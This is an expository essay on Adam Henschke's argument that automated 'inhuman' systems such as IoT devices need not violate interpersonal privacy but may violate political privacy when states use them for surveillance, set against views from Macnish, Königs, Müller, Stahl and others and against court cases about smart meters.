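# Adam Henschke on privacy, the Internet of Things and state surveillance

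## The question and the 2017 book behind it

Adam Henschke is an applied ethicist who works on the overlap of ethics, technology and security. When his first book came out in 2017, he was a lecturer at the National Security College of the Australian National University and a research fellow at Delft University of Technology.

In *Privacy, the Internet of Things and State Surveillance* (2020), Henschke asks how to understand privacy when an information system affects people's lives by handling their personal information, but no human operator is in direct contact with that information. He calls such a system "inhuman", meaning that people are absent from the process, not that it is cruel. Personal information here means information about an identifiable person, including whatever someone can infer by combining separate records.

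Familiar invasions of privacy involve a person, such as a neighbour looking through a window or an officer listening to a call. An inhuman system may flag a traveller or turn down a loan without any such person, which makes it harder to say who has invaded anyone's privacy. Henschke argues that such a system does not necessarily violate the privacy that people hold against one another, but it may violate a political kind of privacy if a state uses it for surveillance. He also thinks the technology gives engineers a reason to respect privacy and philosophers a reason to reconsider what it is.

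### What a connected device does

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday objects fitted with sensors and network links, which exchange data and can act on the physical world. A survey of the ethical issues, *The Internet of Things* (Allhoff and Henschke, 2018), describes its three main elements as sensors, processors, and actuators (parts that move or change something physical). One of its examples is a door lock that opens when its owner's smartphone comes within five metres.

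The lock works in four steps. First, sensors in the phone and the lock detect that the two are close together. The devices then exchange signals to confirm that they belong to the same household. Next, a processor infers that the owner is at the door. Finally, an actuator draws back the bolt. No person has watched the door or approved the entry. The inference can be wrong because the lock detects the phone, not its owner, so a thief carrying the phone would also get in.

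Allhoff and Henschke use "decision" for any process that weighs inputs and results in a change in the world. In that sense, the lock decides to open. They think this separates the IoT from the older internet, where a physical effect usually depended on a person reading a message and acting on it.

Delicado, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in the Age of the Internet of Things*, describe such household devices as increasingly common, including robot vacuum cleaners, security cameras and smart speakers. They interviewed members of 21 households in Portugal between January and July 2023. Nearly all the interviewees had degrees and five worked in information technology, which matches the typical user in larger surveys, though the researchers expect ownership to spread well beyond that group. The interviews cannot show what share of homes own a device, but they do show how owners feel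 about the data. People liked the personalised service, feared that companies would sell what they collected, and often felt powerless to do anything about it.

### The physical and informational layers

Henschke (2017), in *The internet of things and dual layers of ethical concern*, compares the IoT to a massively distributed set of robots and divides its ethical problems between two layers. The main concern is safety in the physical layer and control over information in the informational layer. For the door lock, the physical concern is whether the bolt holds against a burglar, and the informational concern is who gets the record of when the household comes and goes.

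The two concerns can conflict. A manufacturer that can reach the lock remotely can repair a dangerous fault overnight, but the same connection gives a hacker a way in. If the manufacturer closes the connection, the information is safer but the fault stays. Henschke treats this as a problem of moral pluralism, meaning that different values apply to the two layers and there is no common measure for deciding which comes first. Designers, policymakers and users may have to prioritize one layer over the other.

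Information can also create physical danger without any hacking. Allhoff and Henschke cite the fitness app Strava, which published a world map of its users' exercise, built from a billion activities. Viewers could pick out soldiers' jogging routes and the busiest buildings on military bases. A single run around a perimeter fence reveals very little, so the soldiers had no reason to think their uploads would reveal the layout of the base.

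The 2020 paper is mainly about the informational layer. Its background is Henschke's earlier work on how small records add up.

### From separate records to a virtual identity

Henschke's book *Ethics in an Age of Surveillance* (2017) grew out of his doctoral thesis. Its central term is "virtual identity", the picture of a person built from information about them.

In their 2018 survey, Allhoff and Henschke give the example of a connected coffee machine that starts twice on a Friday morning instead of once, while the smart shower also runs more than usual. Neither fact alone is worth hiding, but anyone who has both records can guess that the resident had company overnight, and can guess much more if the pattern repeats every Friday. Allhoff and Henschke add that encrypting a message's contents does not solve the problem, because the metadata can be revealing too.

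Metadata is data about a communication, rather than what the parties said. For a telephone call, it includes the two numbers, the time, the duration and the mast that carried the signal.

A woman rings her doctor's surgery on Monday and speaks for three minutes. On Wednesday a hospital cancer clinic rings her, and they speak for eleven minutes. Straight afterwards she talks to her sister for an hour. On Friday she calls a solicitor who specialises in wills. Anyone with a directory can put names to the numbers. Each call is unremarkable by itself, but the sequence suggests that she is seriously ill and that her sister knows.

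The suggestion may be false, since she may be arranging treatment for her father, who has no telephone. Her virtual identity is still that of a sick woman, and an insurer who relies on it will treat her as one. She cannot correct the error because she does not know about it.

Investigators have drawn inferences of this kind in real cases. Allhoff and Henschke describe how, in 2012, David Petraeus, then director of the US Central Intelligence Agency, and his biographer Paula Broadwell left each other messages in the drafts folder of a shared email account to create less data. Investigators matched the times and internet addresses of the log-ins to hotels where they knew Broadwell had stayed. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant before obtaining the mobile phone tower records they had used to place a suspect near several robberies.

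These cases bear on a common defence of bulk collection, that call records invade hardly anyone's privacy yet are crucial for understanding terrorist networks. Kevin Macnish, a philosopher of surveillance, reports this defence in a 2018 review of *Ethics in an Age of Surveillance*. Its two claims are in tension, because records that can show who belongs to a terrorist network can also show who belongs to a trade union or a circle of patients. A defender can reply that the agencies examine only the records of a few suspects. A defender who says this accepts that the records are revealing, and the defence then depends entirely on whether anybody looks at them.

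### Why the picture matters morally

Henschke needs to explain what is wrong with gathering trivial facts, and he argues in his opening chapter that simple ethical theories do not explain it. His "problem of insignificance" is an objection to simple consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong only if it has bad results. One way to reconstruct it is that a consequentialist who weighs each record separately finds no harm in any of them, so the total harm is also zero. A companion "problem of involvement" is an objection to simple appeals to autonomy.

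His own explanation starts from the nature of information. As Macnish sets out the book's argument, someone aggregates trivial data into a virtual identity, which conveys highly personal information that none of the pieces contained. Collecting the data would be harmless if they stayed isolated and had only the meaning that people impose on them. Because they are aggregated, they should be judged together. In the 2018 survey, Allhoff and Henschke repeat the point, comparing a virtual identity to a patient's medical information, which it can come to match in how much it reveals. They infer that regulators may need to adapt the rules for medical data to connected devices.

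The book also considers whether people own the information about them. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke argued that people come to own an unowned thing by putting their labour into it. This theory is hard to apply to data, because it is unclear what labour a shopper or a caller has put into the record of a purchase or a call. According to Macnish, Henschke turns instead to a neglected remark in Hegel, that nobody should be denied the chance to possess what they need to realise themselves as individuals. This gives people a claim over information about them even if they did not make it.

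Surveillance that produces virtual identities may violate privacy, misuse what belongs to a person, or alter someone's chances in life without their knowledge or control. Henschke classifies these harms in a chapter on institutions that uses Edward Snowden's disclosures as its case. The woman in the telephone example could lose chances because the insurer may charge her more or refuse her cover, and she may never learn why. She would be no better off if software had set the premium from the same records and no employee had read them.

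Henschke's final chapter opens with a section headed "Surveillance Is Good", and he does not conclude that surveillance should stop. He then discusses which purposes justify using personal information and how engineers might design surveillance systems with moral values in mind.

### Privacy as a cluster

*Unity in Privacy Diversity*, an article in the *South Carolina Law Review*, divides theories of privacy broadly into two types. Unitary theories look for one conceptual core that every case of privacy shares, while pluralist theories distinguish several types of privacy and do not reduce them to one.

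Henschke is a pluralist about privacy, which he describes as "a cluster of related conceptions". In a passage Macnish quotes, he objects that the older debate's singular concept is "unable to recognise the moral weight of innocuous personal information". For example, a theory that equates privacy with the protection of intimate secrets does not cover data from a coffee machine.

Henschke builds the cluster from the work of Daniel Solove, Helen Nissenbaum and Jeroen van den Hoven. Nissenbaum, for example, holds that every social setting has its own norms about who may pass which information to whom. A doctor may pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but if it reaches the patient's employer, that breaks the norms of the medical setting, even if the employer keeps it confidential. Henschke also treats privacy as a social good, with limits, and draws on the idea of data protection.

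The two-part answer of 2020 is much easier to state on a cluster view, which treats privacy as several related things rather than one, because the same system can then violate one of them and leave another intact. But a pluralist has to explain why all the members of the cluster deserve the name. Someone who doubts that political privacy is privacy, and would call it liberty or security against power, will not be persuaded by being told that the concept is plural.

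Macnish finds problems in the theories of all three scholars and would have liked Henschke to criticise them, but Henschke is almost entirely positive. He thinks the resulting account of privacy, centred on information and secrecy, suits the book's purpose but is not a complete theory. He also criticises the book for largely ignoring work in surveillance studies, where researchers already had a term for the virtual identity, the "data double", and he does not find the harms the book identifies particularly novel. Even so, his overall verdict is strongly favourable. He calls the book "the first serious, full-length philosophical examination of surveillance" and expects later writers to have to deal with it.

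### The 2020 special issue

Henschke's paper appeared in *The Ethics of State Mass Surveillance* (2020), a special issue of *Moral Philosophy and Politics* guest-edited by Peter Königs. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked documents showing how the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, collected communications data in bulk. Campaign groups including Amnesty International and Privacy International took GCHQ to the European Court of Human Rights. Much of the philosophical argument that followed was about data that agencies had stored but no analyst had opened.

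In the themed part of the issue, Macnish asked whether mass surveillance is a matter of privacy at all, Patrick Taylor Smith offered a neo-republican theory of when state surveillance is just, and Frej Klem Thomsen wrote on police body-worn cameras. Henschke's paper came last. His subject extended the Snowden problem, because a connected device can act on the data it collects. An unopened archive of call records may affect nobody for years, whereas a smart lock, or a border gate built on the same principle, responds at once.

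Allhoff and Henschke note that the book (pages 257–261) rejects the idea that "non-semantic" information, roughly information that a system processes without anyone grasping what it means, is free of privacy concerns. Three years after the book, Henschke held that a system with no human reader does not necessarily violate privacy between persons. The two positions are compatible, since a privacy concern can fall short of a violation, or can involve political privacy rather than privacy between persons. But the later position concedes a point that a reader of the book might have expected him to contest, and that the agencies' defenders care about most.

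## Whether a system that no person reads can violate privacy

### What counts as an inhuman system

When a smart lock lets its owner in and nobody at the manufacturer learns that she is home, the lock is an "inhuman system" as Henschke uses the term in *Privacy, the Internet of Things and State Surveillance*.

An archive that people seldom open is a different case. Peter Königs, the guest editor of the special issue, observes in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* (2022) that modern agencies collect huge amounts of data and that people look at only a small proportion of it. An analyst who opens one caller's records has come into contact with that caller's information. No one has yet read the other callers' records, but someone may later.

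It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular use of a system is inhuman than whether the system itself is. If a technician opens the lock's log to trace a fault, he learns when the household came home last week, even though the lock hasn't changed.

### The argument in steps

Henschke concludes that an inhuman system does not necessarily violate interpersonal privacy, the kind that one person can violate in relation to another. The premises below reconstruct how he could reach that conclusion.

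1. Someone violates a person's interpersonal privacy only if somebody comes to grasp information about that person.
2. A connected system can collect personal information, combine it and act on the result without anybody grasping it.
3. The system is not a person and does not itself grasp what the information means.
4. So the system can run without violating anyone's interpersonal privacy.

Suppose a bank's software combines an applicant's purchases with his location records and turns down his loan, perhaps because of an error, but no employee learns where he has been. On these premises, the bank may have treated him unfairly without violating his interpersonal privacy.

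The conclusion that inhuman systems do not necessarily violate interpersonal privacy would still be true if most of them did. To refute it, a critic has to show that every such system violates interpersonal privacy, for instance because collecting the information is already a violation.

It also matters that Henschke writes of violating privacy, which Elliott and Soifer (2022) distinguish from losing it in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*. They say that people lose privacy when a private paper blows out of a window and a passer-by innocently reads it, but that someone violates their privacy by deliberately acquiring the information when it is improper to do so. The bank could therefore defend itself by showing that the applicant had agreed to have his records read, whether a machine or an employee read them.

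Henschke's references include the philosopher Paul Grice's article "Meaning" (1957) and Luciano Floridi's book *The Philosophy of Information* (2011). Both help to explain how a system could handle information without understanding it, although applying them to the lock is again a reconstruction. Grice distinguished natural meaning, as when spots mean measles, from the meaning that a speaker intends a hearer to recognise, as when three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. The spots mean measles whether or not a doctor sees them. Similarly, a phone's signal indicates that its owner is near the door, and the lock can respond to it although nobody has told anybody anything.

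Floridi defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and true. He also recognises environmental information, such as tree rings, which correspond to the tree's age even if nobody counts them. The lock has something like environmental information, because its internal state varies with the owner's whereabouts, but it does not understand that she is home.

Someone could accept both distinctions and still hold that a device that tracks a woman's whereabouts invades her privacy. Most of the dispute is therefore about the first premise, that a violation requires someone to understand the information.

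### From Posner to Macnish

Defenders of surveillance relied on a similar premise well before Henschke. In December 2005 President George W. Bush admitted ordering the National Security Agency to listen in on communications without the relevant court orders. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended such programmes that month in a *Washington Post* article, *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005). He wrote that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not sentient and its initial sifting keeps intelligence officers from reading most of the data.

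Posner also defended the officers who read what the software selects. He thought the only valid objection was that officials might use the material to blackmail or intimidate political enemies, and he considered this unlikely because American government had become "a sieve" that could not hide such abuse. This defence is awkward because a government that leaks so easily might also leak its citizens' private information. The claim about computers does not support it either, since the officers who read the messages are sentient.

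Kevin Macnish, who reviewed Henschke's book, uses a different test. In *Mass Surveillance*, Macnish (2020) defines informational privacy in terms of actual access by someone who can understand what the information means. On this definition, automated systems that lack understanding cannot by themselves diminish privacy. Understanding is a better test than sentience, because a dog is sentient but its owner loses no privacy when it looks at her open diary.

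The appeal to understanding draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce replies that look fluent. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle infers that no computer understands anything merely by running a program.

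Suppose the symbols in the Chinese room are a patient's medical notes. The man could pass a correct statement of her diagnosis out of the room without learning that she is ill. She would lose no privacy to him, though she would lose some to any Chinese speaker outside who reads the reply.

Macnish makes the stronger claim that systems without understanding *cannot* by themselves diminish privacy. Henschke says only that the IoT does not *necessarily* violate interpersonal privacy. Macnish still calls mass surveillance "deeply problematic" but thinks privacy is not the most significant problem with it, whereas Henschke thinks a state's use of the IoT may violate privacy of a political kind.

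### The diary in the coffee shop

Macnish had already linked privacy to access in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018). He argued against the control account, on which people lose privacy when they lose control over information about themselves. The philosopher Beate Rössler, for example, counts something as private if a person can control access to it. On the rival access account, people lose privacy only when someone actually accesses the information.

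Königs retells Macnish's main example, in which a woman leaves her diary on a table in a coffee shop. When she comes back, a stranger who has had it for thirty minutes returns it unopened. She had no control over the diary during that time, but it seems wrong to say that she lost any privacy. Philosophers call this a threatened loss case. If bulk collection is like this case, an agency that stores millions of emails and opens none has not reduced anyone's privacy.

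The comparison favors the agency, because the stranger did not take the diary and he gave it back. Suppose he had photocopied every page and locked the copies in a safe, unread, in case they became useful. Many people would say he had already wronged the woman. An access theorist can agree and say that he wronged her by exposing her to a risk, but did not reduce her privacy. That position is consistent, but the original example gives someone who thinks the photocopying itself invades her privacy no reason to accept it.

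Elliott and Soifer have terms for this disagreement. They distinguish a "security interest" in avoiding the harm that others could do with information about us from an interest in "privacy per se", which arises because we care how others perceive us. To show that one interest can be violated without the other, they use the philosopher Tony Doyle's example of a "perfect voyeur", who watches a woman but never does anything harmful with what he learns. He violates her privacy but leaves her security interests intact.

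The loan software is the reverse of the voyeur case, because it harms the applicant although nobody has watched him. If "privacy" properly refers to privacy per se, Henschke's conclusion about interpersonal privacy looks right, and the applicant's complaint is about security or fairness. Elliott and Soifer think most people who worry about privacy and AI are in fact worried about security interests.

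A control theorist does not have to say that the woman in the coffee shop lost privacy. In *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, another paper from the special issue, Leonhard Menges defends a version of the control account that relies on the distinction between leeway control and source control. The woman has leeway control over her diary if she can determine whether others read it. She has source control if any information from the diary that reaches others does so through her own choice. While the stranger had the diary, the woman lacked leeway control, but she kept source control because no information reached him against her will.

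Menges holds that privacy is a matter of source control. Königs points out that Menges therefore agrees with Macnish that modern government surveillance involves very little loss of privacy, even though the two disagree about what privacy is. Either theory can thus support Henschke's conclusion.

A control theorist can still object if he insists on leeway, the ability to prevent access. On that view, a company that stores recordings from a smart speaker reduces the owner's privacy if she cannot stop people from playing them, even if nobody does. The original diary case is difficult for this theorist because the woman also could not stop the stranger from reading the diary. He has to say that she lost privacy for half an hour, or explain why a short and accidental loss of leeway does not count.

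### Two ways of dividing privacy in two

Königs doubts that much depends on which account is right. Macnish himself thinks that government surveillance is wrong even when it leaves privacy intact, so the surveillance would not become acceptable if the access account were right. Königs therefore avoids the dispute by stipulating two concepts. A person loses "access privacy" when someone accesses information about them, and "control privacy" as soon as they lose control over that information, whether or not anyone looks at it. Surveillance without human readers reduces control privacy and leaves access privacy mostly intact.

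Like Macnish, he thinks that people lose privacy, in the ordinary English sense of the word, only when a human being gains access. He does not claim that the ordinary word is ambiguous. His stipulation lets him ask directly whether a loss of control is bad in itself, which he tests by imagining a perfectly benign state.

In a note, Königs says that Henschke also distinguishes two concepts of privacy but draws the distinction differently. Königs divides privacy by what happens to the information, and his concepts apply equally to a neighbour, a company and a government. Henschke divides it by the parties involved, into interpersonal privacy between individuals and political privacy between citizens and the state.

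A company might store recordings from a smart speaker that nobody ever plays. In Königs's terms, the speaker's owner has lost control privacy but kept access privacy. In Henschke's terms, the company has not necessarily violated her interpersonal privacy, and political privacy is not at issue unless a state uses the recordings. If the police copy the recordings and never play them, she has still lost only control privacy in Königs's sense, but for Henschke the transfer to the police may be decisive.

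### The people behind the machine

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people really are absent. The philosopher Vincent Müller challenged that assumption two years after Posner's article, in a paper that appeared in print as *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?* (2009). He agrees that nobody violates privacy unless someone understands the information, but he thinks that data mining, the automated search for unforeseen patterns in data, violates it anyway. If the machine understands what it analyses, it breaches privacy itself, and if it does not, a person must complete the analysis and breaches privacy by doing so.

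Müller brings in a human because searches for rare kinds of people produce many false alarms. In a country of 50 million people with 500 terrorists, software that flags 99 per cent of the terrorists and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 495 terrorists and about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. The police can do little with such a list until somebody looks at the individuals on it. Müller cites a US counterterrorism database with 325,000 names, which officials said belonged to more than 200,000 people. About 32,000 of them were labelled "armed and dangerous" but had such a low handling code that nobody would inform the FBI if they turned up.

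Müller concludes more from the dilemma than it supports. In the imaginary country, investigators look at about 500,500 people, and no human has read the data of the other 49.5 million. Posner could say that the software had protected them. The claim that a human must complete the analysis also depends on what the analysis is for. Müller was thinking of security investigations, where a wrong answer may put an innocent person under suspicion. Loan software can act on a probability and leave the applicant to bear the consequences of a mistake. No human completes that analysis, so the system is inhuman in Henschke's sense. A human reviewer would catch some of the errors, but would have to read the applicant's records to do so.

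People can also learn from a system's output without seeing its data. Müller describes CAPPS II, an American system for screening air passengers, which would query several databases and classify each traveller as green, yellow or red. Yellow would mean extra scrutiny, and red would mean informing the police. A guard who sees a red label learns that the system rates the traveller as dangerous, without reading any of the traveller's records. Because personal information includes inferences drawn from separate records, the guard is in contact with personal information. An automatic gate that stayed shut would not put anyone in the guard's position.

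In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that a global team of Amazon workers was listening to recordings from customers' Echo speakers, which run the voice assistant Alexa, and Amazon admitted it. A customer might reasonably have thought her speaker was an inhuman system, since a machine answered her, but people heard some of the recordings and she could not tell which.

On the access account, customers lost privacy whenever a worker listened and understood. Whether Amazon violated their privacy depends on what the customers had agreed to. Henschke's conclusion concerns only information that no operator handles, so the case does not refute it. But the case does make his conclusion harder to apply to a real product, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company's staff are listening, and the company can assign listeners without changing the device.

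### Machines that answer questions

Müller could write at the time that almost everyone agreed that computers did not understand anything. Language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, have since made this much less obvious. Given the telephone records of the woman in the earlier example, who heard from a cancer clinic and then called her sister, a model can produce an answer stating that she may be seriously ill and may have told her sister, but that the patient could be someone else.

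Searle's thought experiment already assumes that the room gives fluent replies, so this performance does not refute him. His critics answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room may understand Chinese even if he does not. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is just the ability to use information in certain ways or requires something more, such as consciousness. If ability is enough, there is a good case that a model understands the woman's calls when it draws inferences from them and corrects itself when challenged. On Macnish's definition, it could then diminish her privacy with no human present, and Müller's dilemma implies the same about a machine that understands. If understanding requires consciousness, Macnish's argument still holds, but he needs a reason to think that the models are not conscious.

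Henschke's conclusion depends less on whether a model can understand what it processes. It concerns privacy between persons, so even if a model understood the woman's calls, it would still be an open question whether the model was a person. He also says only "not necessarily", so the example of the smart lock, which understands nothing on any view, would be enough to support him.

Elliott and Soifer also give beings with semantic understanding a significant role in privacy, but their account suggests that a machine that understands nothing could still damage what makes privacy valuable. They think people build a persona by choosing what to reveal to whom, and learn about themselves from the response. If someone who wants to seem witty makes a joke and nobody laughs, she may conclude that she is less witty than she thought. This works only if she knows things about herself that her audience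 does not. A system that draws on records from many devices may contain more information about her than she has herself, and if it hides its profile of her, she gets no reaction to learn from.

Language models also make it easier for people to gain access. Müller recalls that the East German secret police, the Stasi, employed people to steam open letters and read them, but could not check all the outgoing mail. A 2002 presentation on Total Information Awareness, a US proposal to combine bank, tax, medical and communications records, gave its automation goal as "read everything without reading everything". An officer can now ask a language model what a particular woman has been worried about this month and get a two-line answer drawn from thousands of messages. He has opened none of them, but he has learned and understood something about her, so on the access account she has lost privacy.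 To rely on that account, an agency would have to show that nobody has opened her messages or asked a model about her.

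## Privacy as a claim against the state

Suppose that a police force, rather than a bank, runs software that combines records of people's purchases and movements, and no officer ever reads them. Henschke's conclusion about interpersonal privacy applies to the police as well as the bank, but in *Privacy, the Internet of Things and State Surveillance* he allows that citizens may still have a complaint under "a political notion of privacy".

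In a later chapter, *Privacy as Digital Sovereignty* (2024), Henschke describes this political notion more broadly, as a matter between individuals and institutions. Citizens and their state are still the main case, but he now includes consumers and private companies because the internet has reached almost every part of daily life. He proposes a third way of thinking about privacy, as digital sovereignty, for cases where intelligence agencies collect information about the citizens of other states.

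### From power to privacy

The steps below reconstruct how someone could reach the 2020 conclusion about the state.

1. A state has coercive power over its citizens, so it owes them a justification when it uses information about them to exercise or extend that power.
2. A connected system can exercise or extend that power although no official reads the information.
3. So a state can fail to give citizens what it owes them even if no official reads anything.
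4. A failure of this kind is a violation of privacy, and not only of liberty or fairness.

In discussing political legitimacy, the moral right to make and enforce laws, Königs explains well why the state is different from a neighbour. Someone can refuse to pay a fine, skip the court hearing and keep driving without a licence, but eventually officers will take them to prison by force. Most people would be appalled if a neighbour raised money for charity by threatening to lock them in her basement. Surveillance helps the state enforce its laws, so Königs thinks it needs the same justification as the state's other means of coercion.

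The contrast between the state and companies is not always sharp. A customer who distrusts a smart speaker can unplug it, but she may have only one electricity supplier, and being turned down by a bank can affect her more than a parking fine from the state. This may be a reason to extend political privacy to include claims against companies, as Henschke later did.

Königs describes a case that supports the second step, though he does not intend it to. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Taiwan's government worked with telephone companies to track the phones of people in quarantine. This "digital fence" notified the authorities when someone left the place where they had to stay. If a woman stayed at home throughout her quarantine, the software might never have sent an alert, and perhaps no official learned anything about her movements. The fence still helped to keep her indoors, and the state needed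 a justification for it whether or not anybody looked at her location.

Surveillance without a human reader may even make the state more powerful. Königs cites an estimate that roughly one in thirty East German citizens served as an informer. Unlike software, informers can refuse, leave things out or warn the person they are watching, and a government that depends on so many of them has to keep them loyal. Königs also observes that new technology may have led some democracies into surveillance they would not otherwise have attempted.

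The fourth step is the hardest to defend. A critic could accept all the claims about coercion and still say that the woman in quarantine has a complaint about her liberty, and that calling it a complaint about privacy only obscures this.

### What Griffin's theory of human rights adds

*Privacy, the Internet of Things and State Surveillance* cites *On Human Rights* (2008), by the philosopher James Griffin. Griffin grounds human rights in what he calls normative agency, the capacity to form an idea of a worthwhile life and pursue it. Privacy protects this capacity because people who expect exposure and ridicule will hesitate to talk frankly or try out unpopular ideas. He thinks the human right to privacy is mainly about information, and that some freedoms American courts have defended as privacy, such as access to contraception, belong to liberty.

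Griffin's theory could support the fourth step. Suppose a man wants to attend meetings of a radical party but believes that software will record his phone's location and count the visits against him when he applies for a government job. He has the same reason to stay at home as he would if a clerk kept the list. His complaint can fairly be called a complaint about privacy, because the handling of information about him threatens the interest that Griffin thinks privacy protects.

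But Griffin does not explain why the state should be special. He does not think that human rights are by definition claims against governments, and a private employer who kept the same record could deter the man just as well. The argument therefore needs both Griffin's account of what privacy is for and a separate account of the state's power. It also works only if people know or suspect that the system exists. If the man has never heard of the software, it does not deter him, and his complaint has to be that the state may use his visits against him without his knowledge.

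Henschke says only that political privacy *may* be violated, which leaves open the possibility that a state could run a connected system and still give its citizens everything it owes them. On the reconstruction above, the state would have to announce the system's purpose before switching it on, and then keep to that purpose. Anyone the software flags would need a way to find out and contest the result. The woman whose telephone records wrongly suggested that she had cancer had no such opportunity.

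### The perfectly benign state

Königs challenges all this with a thought experiment about a stable, well-run democracy that conducts large-scale surveillance. Its safeguards eliminate the risk of an employee looking at the data illicitly or of a leak to the public. The state uses the data only to enforce laws legitimately and justly, and its checks and balances remove any danger that a later government will do otherwise.

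Königs finds nothing objectionable in this state. He thinks citizens should welcome the surveillance because it makes them safer and has no obvious downside. He admits that it makes him uneasy, but he discounts the feeling because people have formed their reactions to surveillance in a world where every real system carries risks.

He concludes that, at least where surveillance is concerned, losing control over one's information matters because someone may look at it or misuse it. He accepts that real states are not benign in this way, and mentions reports that employees of the US National Security Agency had spied on their partners, and security breaches that exposed the data of 50 million Turks and 223 million Brazilians. People therefore have good reason to object to mass collection, but in his view collection gives them no reason beyond the risk of access and misuse.

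If Königs is right, political privacy seems to be just another name for two familiar fears. A defender of political privacy can answer that Königs's example of a benign state proves less than it seems to, because he assumes that the state already provides nearly everything citizens could claim from it. It is democratic, it enforces just laws, and its institutions hold it to its purposes. Such a state may respect political privacy rather than show that there is no such thing, just as repaying a loan does not show that there was never a debt.

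This answer preserves the concept of political privacy, but not as an independent concern, because Königs can say that the safeguards matter only for preventing access and misuse. Political privacy would then protect against nothing beyond those two dangers. To show otherwise, a defender needs a case in which citizens still have a complaint when both dangers are absent.

Königs's position also has a weakness. He holds that human access is bad in itself, even if the officials who read someone's letters are perfectly virtuous and can never tell anyone. His evidence is that people feel exposed or humiliated when others learn intimate things about them, and he suggests taking these feelings at face value. He does not extend the same trust to his own unease about the benign state. But people formed their feelings about being read in a world where readers gossip, so if experience of bad surveillance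 discredits his unease, experience of gossip should cast some doubt on these feelings too. Königs concedes that his argument here rests on intuition and that critics could appeal to the opposite intuition.

### Power that nobody misuses

Patrick Taylor Smith's neo-republican theory suggests one kind of complaint that does not depend on misuse. Neo-republicans hold that people are dominated, and therefore unfree, when someone has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes but could stop at any time.

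Smith argues that modern state surveillance, which relies on information technology and a close partnership with technology companies, gives the state great power and could be a serious source of domination. He does not want to abolish it. Private parties can also dominate people, and surveillance may help the state prevent that, so he thinks companies or individuals who use technology to block it on their own initiative may be acting wrongly. He proposes legal liability that would give technology companies a reason to side with civil society groups and protect the privacy rights of people the state might watch.

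In *How to be free when the state is watching?*, Horňanová (2024) compares liberal and neo-republican accounts of mass surveillance and finds that the neo-republican account better captures how such surveillance threatens freedom.

Neither Smith's theory nor Horňanová's comparison is a reply to Königs's thought experiment, but a neo-republican reply would depend on who controls the safeguards. Suppose a council of wise and incorruptible guardians ran the surveillance, with no risk of access or misuse, and citizens could not remove or overrule them. A neo-republican would still object, because the citizens would depend on the guardians' goodwill, like the slave with the kindly master.

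Königs's state, however, is a democracy with checks and balances, and if citizens control those checks, the neo-republican has no remaining objection. The example of the guardians shows that a person can have a complaint against the state without fearing access or misuse, but not that this complaint applies to the state Königs described. A critic who doubts that political privacy is a kind of privacy will also say that the citizens' complaint against the guardians is about freedom rather than privacy.

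### Speaking to the public and to the police

Titus Stahl, who also wrote for the special issue of *Moral Philosophy and Politics*, considers the issue in terms of democracy. He begins with a protest by groups associated with Black Lives Matter at Grand Central Station in New York in January 2015. Police officers monitored the protest, photographed individual participants and recorded their actions. The protesters wanted people to see them, so it is hard to say that the officers invaded their privacy in the usual sense.

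Stahl distinguishes activities that are accidentally public, such as travelling to work, from those that are intentionally public, such as a political speech. Common arguments for privacy in public places apply well to the commuter, who would avoid being seen if she could, but much less to the speaker, who has chosen an audience. To protect the speaker, Stahl draws on Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who held that a government's legitimacy depends on citizens being able to argue freely with one another in public. Stahl contends that an agency that records their arguments takes part in the conversation, and that its presence undermines their ability to speak as they intend. For example, a protester who means only to persuade passers-by also supplies material for a file when the police record her words.

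This argument challenges Königs's example of a benign state, which assumes that the state's laws are legitimate. If Stahl and Habermas are right, that legitimacy depends on free public argument, which surveillance of political speech would damage even if the police never misused a recording. A state that recorded everything its citizens said in public would then lose the legitimacy that makes it benign. Königs could reply that his state does not record political speech, but that would considerably restrict what it may collect, and he would have accepted the restriction for a reason other than access or misuse.

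Stahl's argument is harder to apply to an inhuman system. A police photographer is plainly present at a protest, but it is less clear that a microphone on a lamp post takes part in anything if no one plays the recording. Perhaps it is enough that the state installed the microphone for its own ends and that the protesters know it is there. The argument also covers only some of the Internet of Things, because a smart speaker may record a political conversation but an electricity meter records no speech.

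### Electricity meters in Naperville and Sacramento

Two American court cases about electricity meters make it unusually easy to separate the role of a human reader from the role of the state. An old-fashioned meter gives one monthly total. A smart meter sends readings over a network many times a day, and the pattern of these readings can show when people get up, go out and go to bed.

The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns the local electricity utility. It replaced residents' analogue meters with smart meters that recorded consumption every fifteen minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. A residents' group sued, and in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that collecting the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The city had argued that residents gave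 up their expectation of privacy by sharing the data with a third party. The court replied that the city was collecting the data itself, and that people do not really choose to share information when they must do so to have electricity at home.

The residents lost anyway, because the court found the search reasonable. The utility collected the data to run a modern grid, its employees were not police officers, and the city had said it would not give customers' data to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings at shorter intervals or made the data easily available to law enforcement.

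In Naperville the readings travel from meter to database automatically. Nobody might see a household's pattern until an employee opens the account to deal with a query, and for many households that may never happen. On Henschke's view, the city has not necessarily violated the interpersonal privacy of those households. Whether it has violated their political privacy is less certain. The city is part of the state and residents cannot easily escape the meter, but his conclusion concerns surveillance programmes, and a grid is not obviously one.

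The ruling partly supports both sides of the argument about the benign state. The court required the city to justify collecting the data, whether or not anyone read them, which is close to the idea of political privacy. But it accepted the justification mostly because of limits on who could access the data and how they could use them, as Königs would expect.

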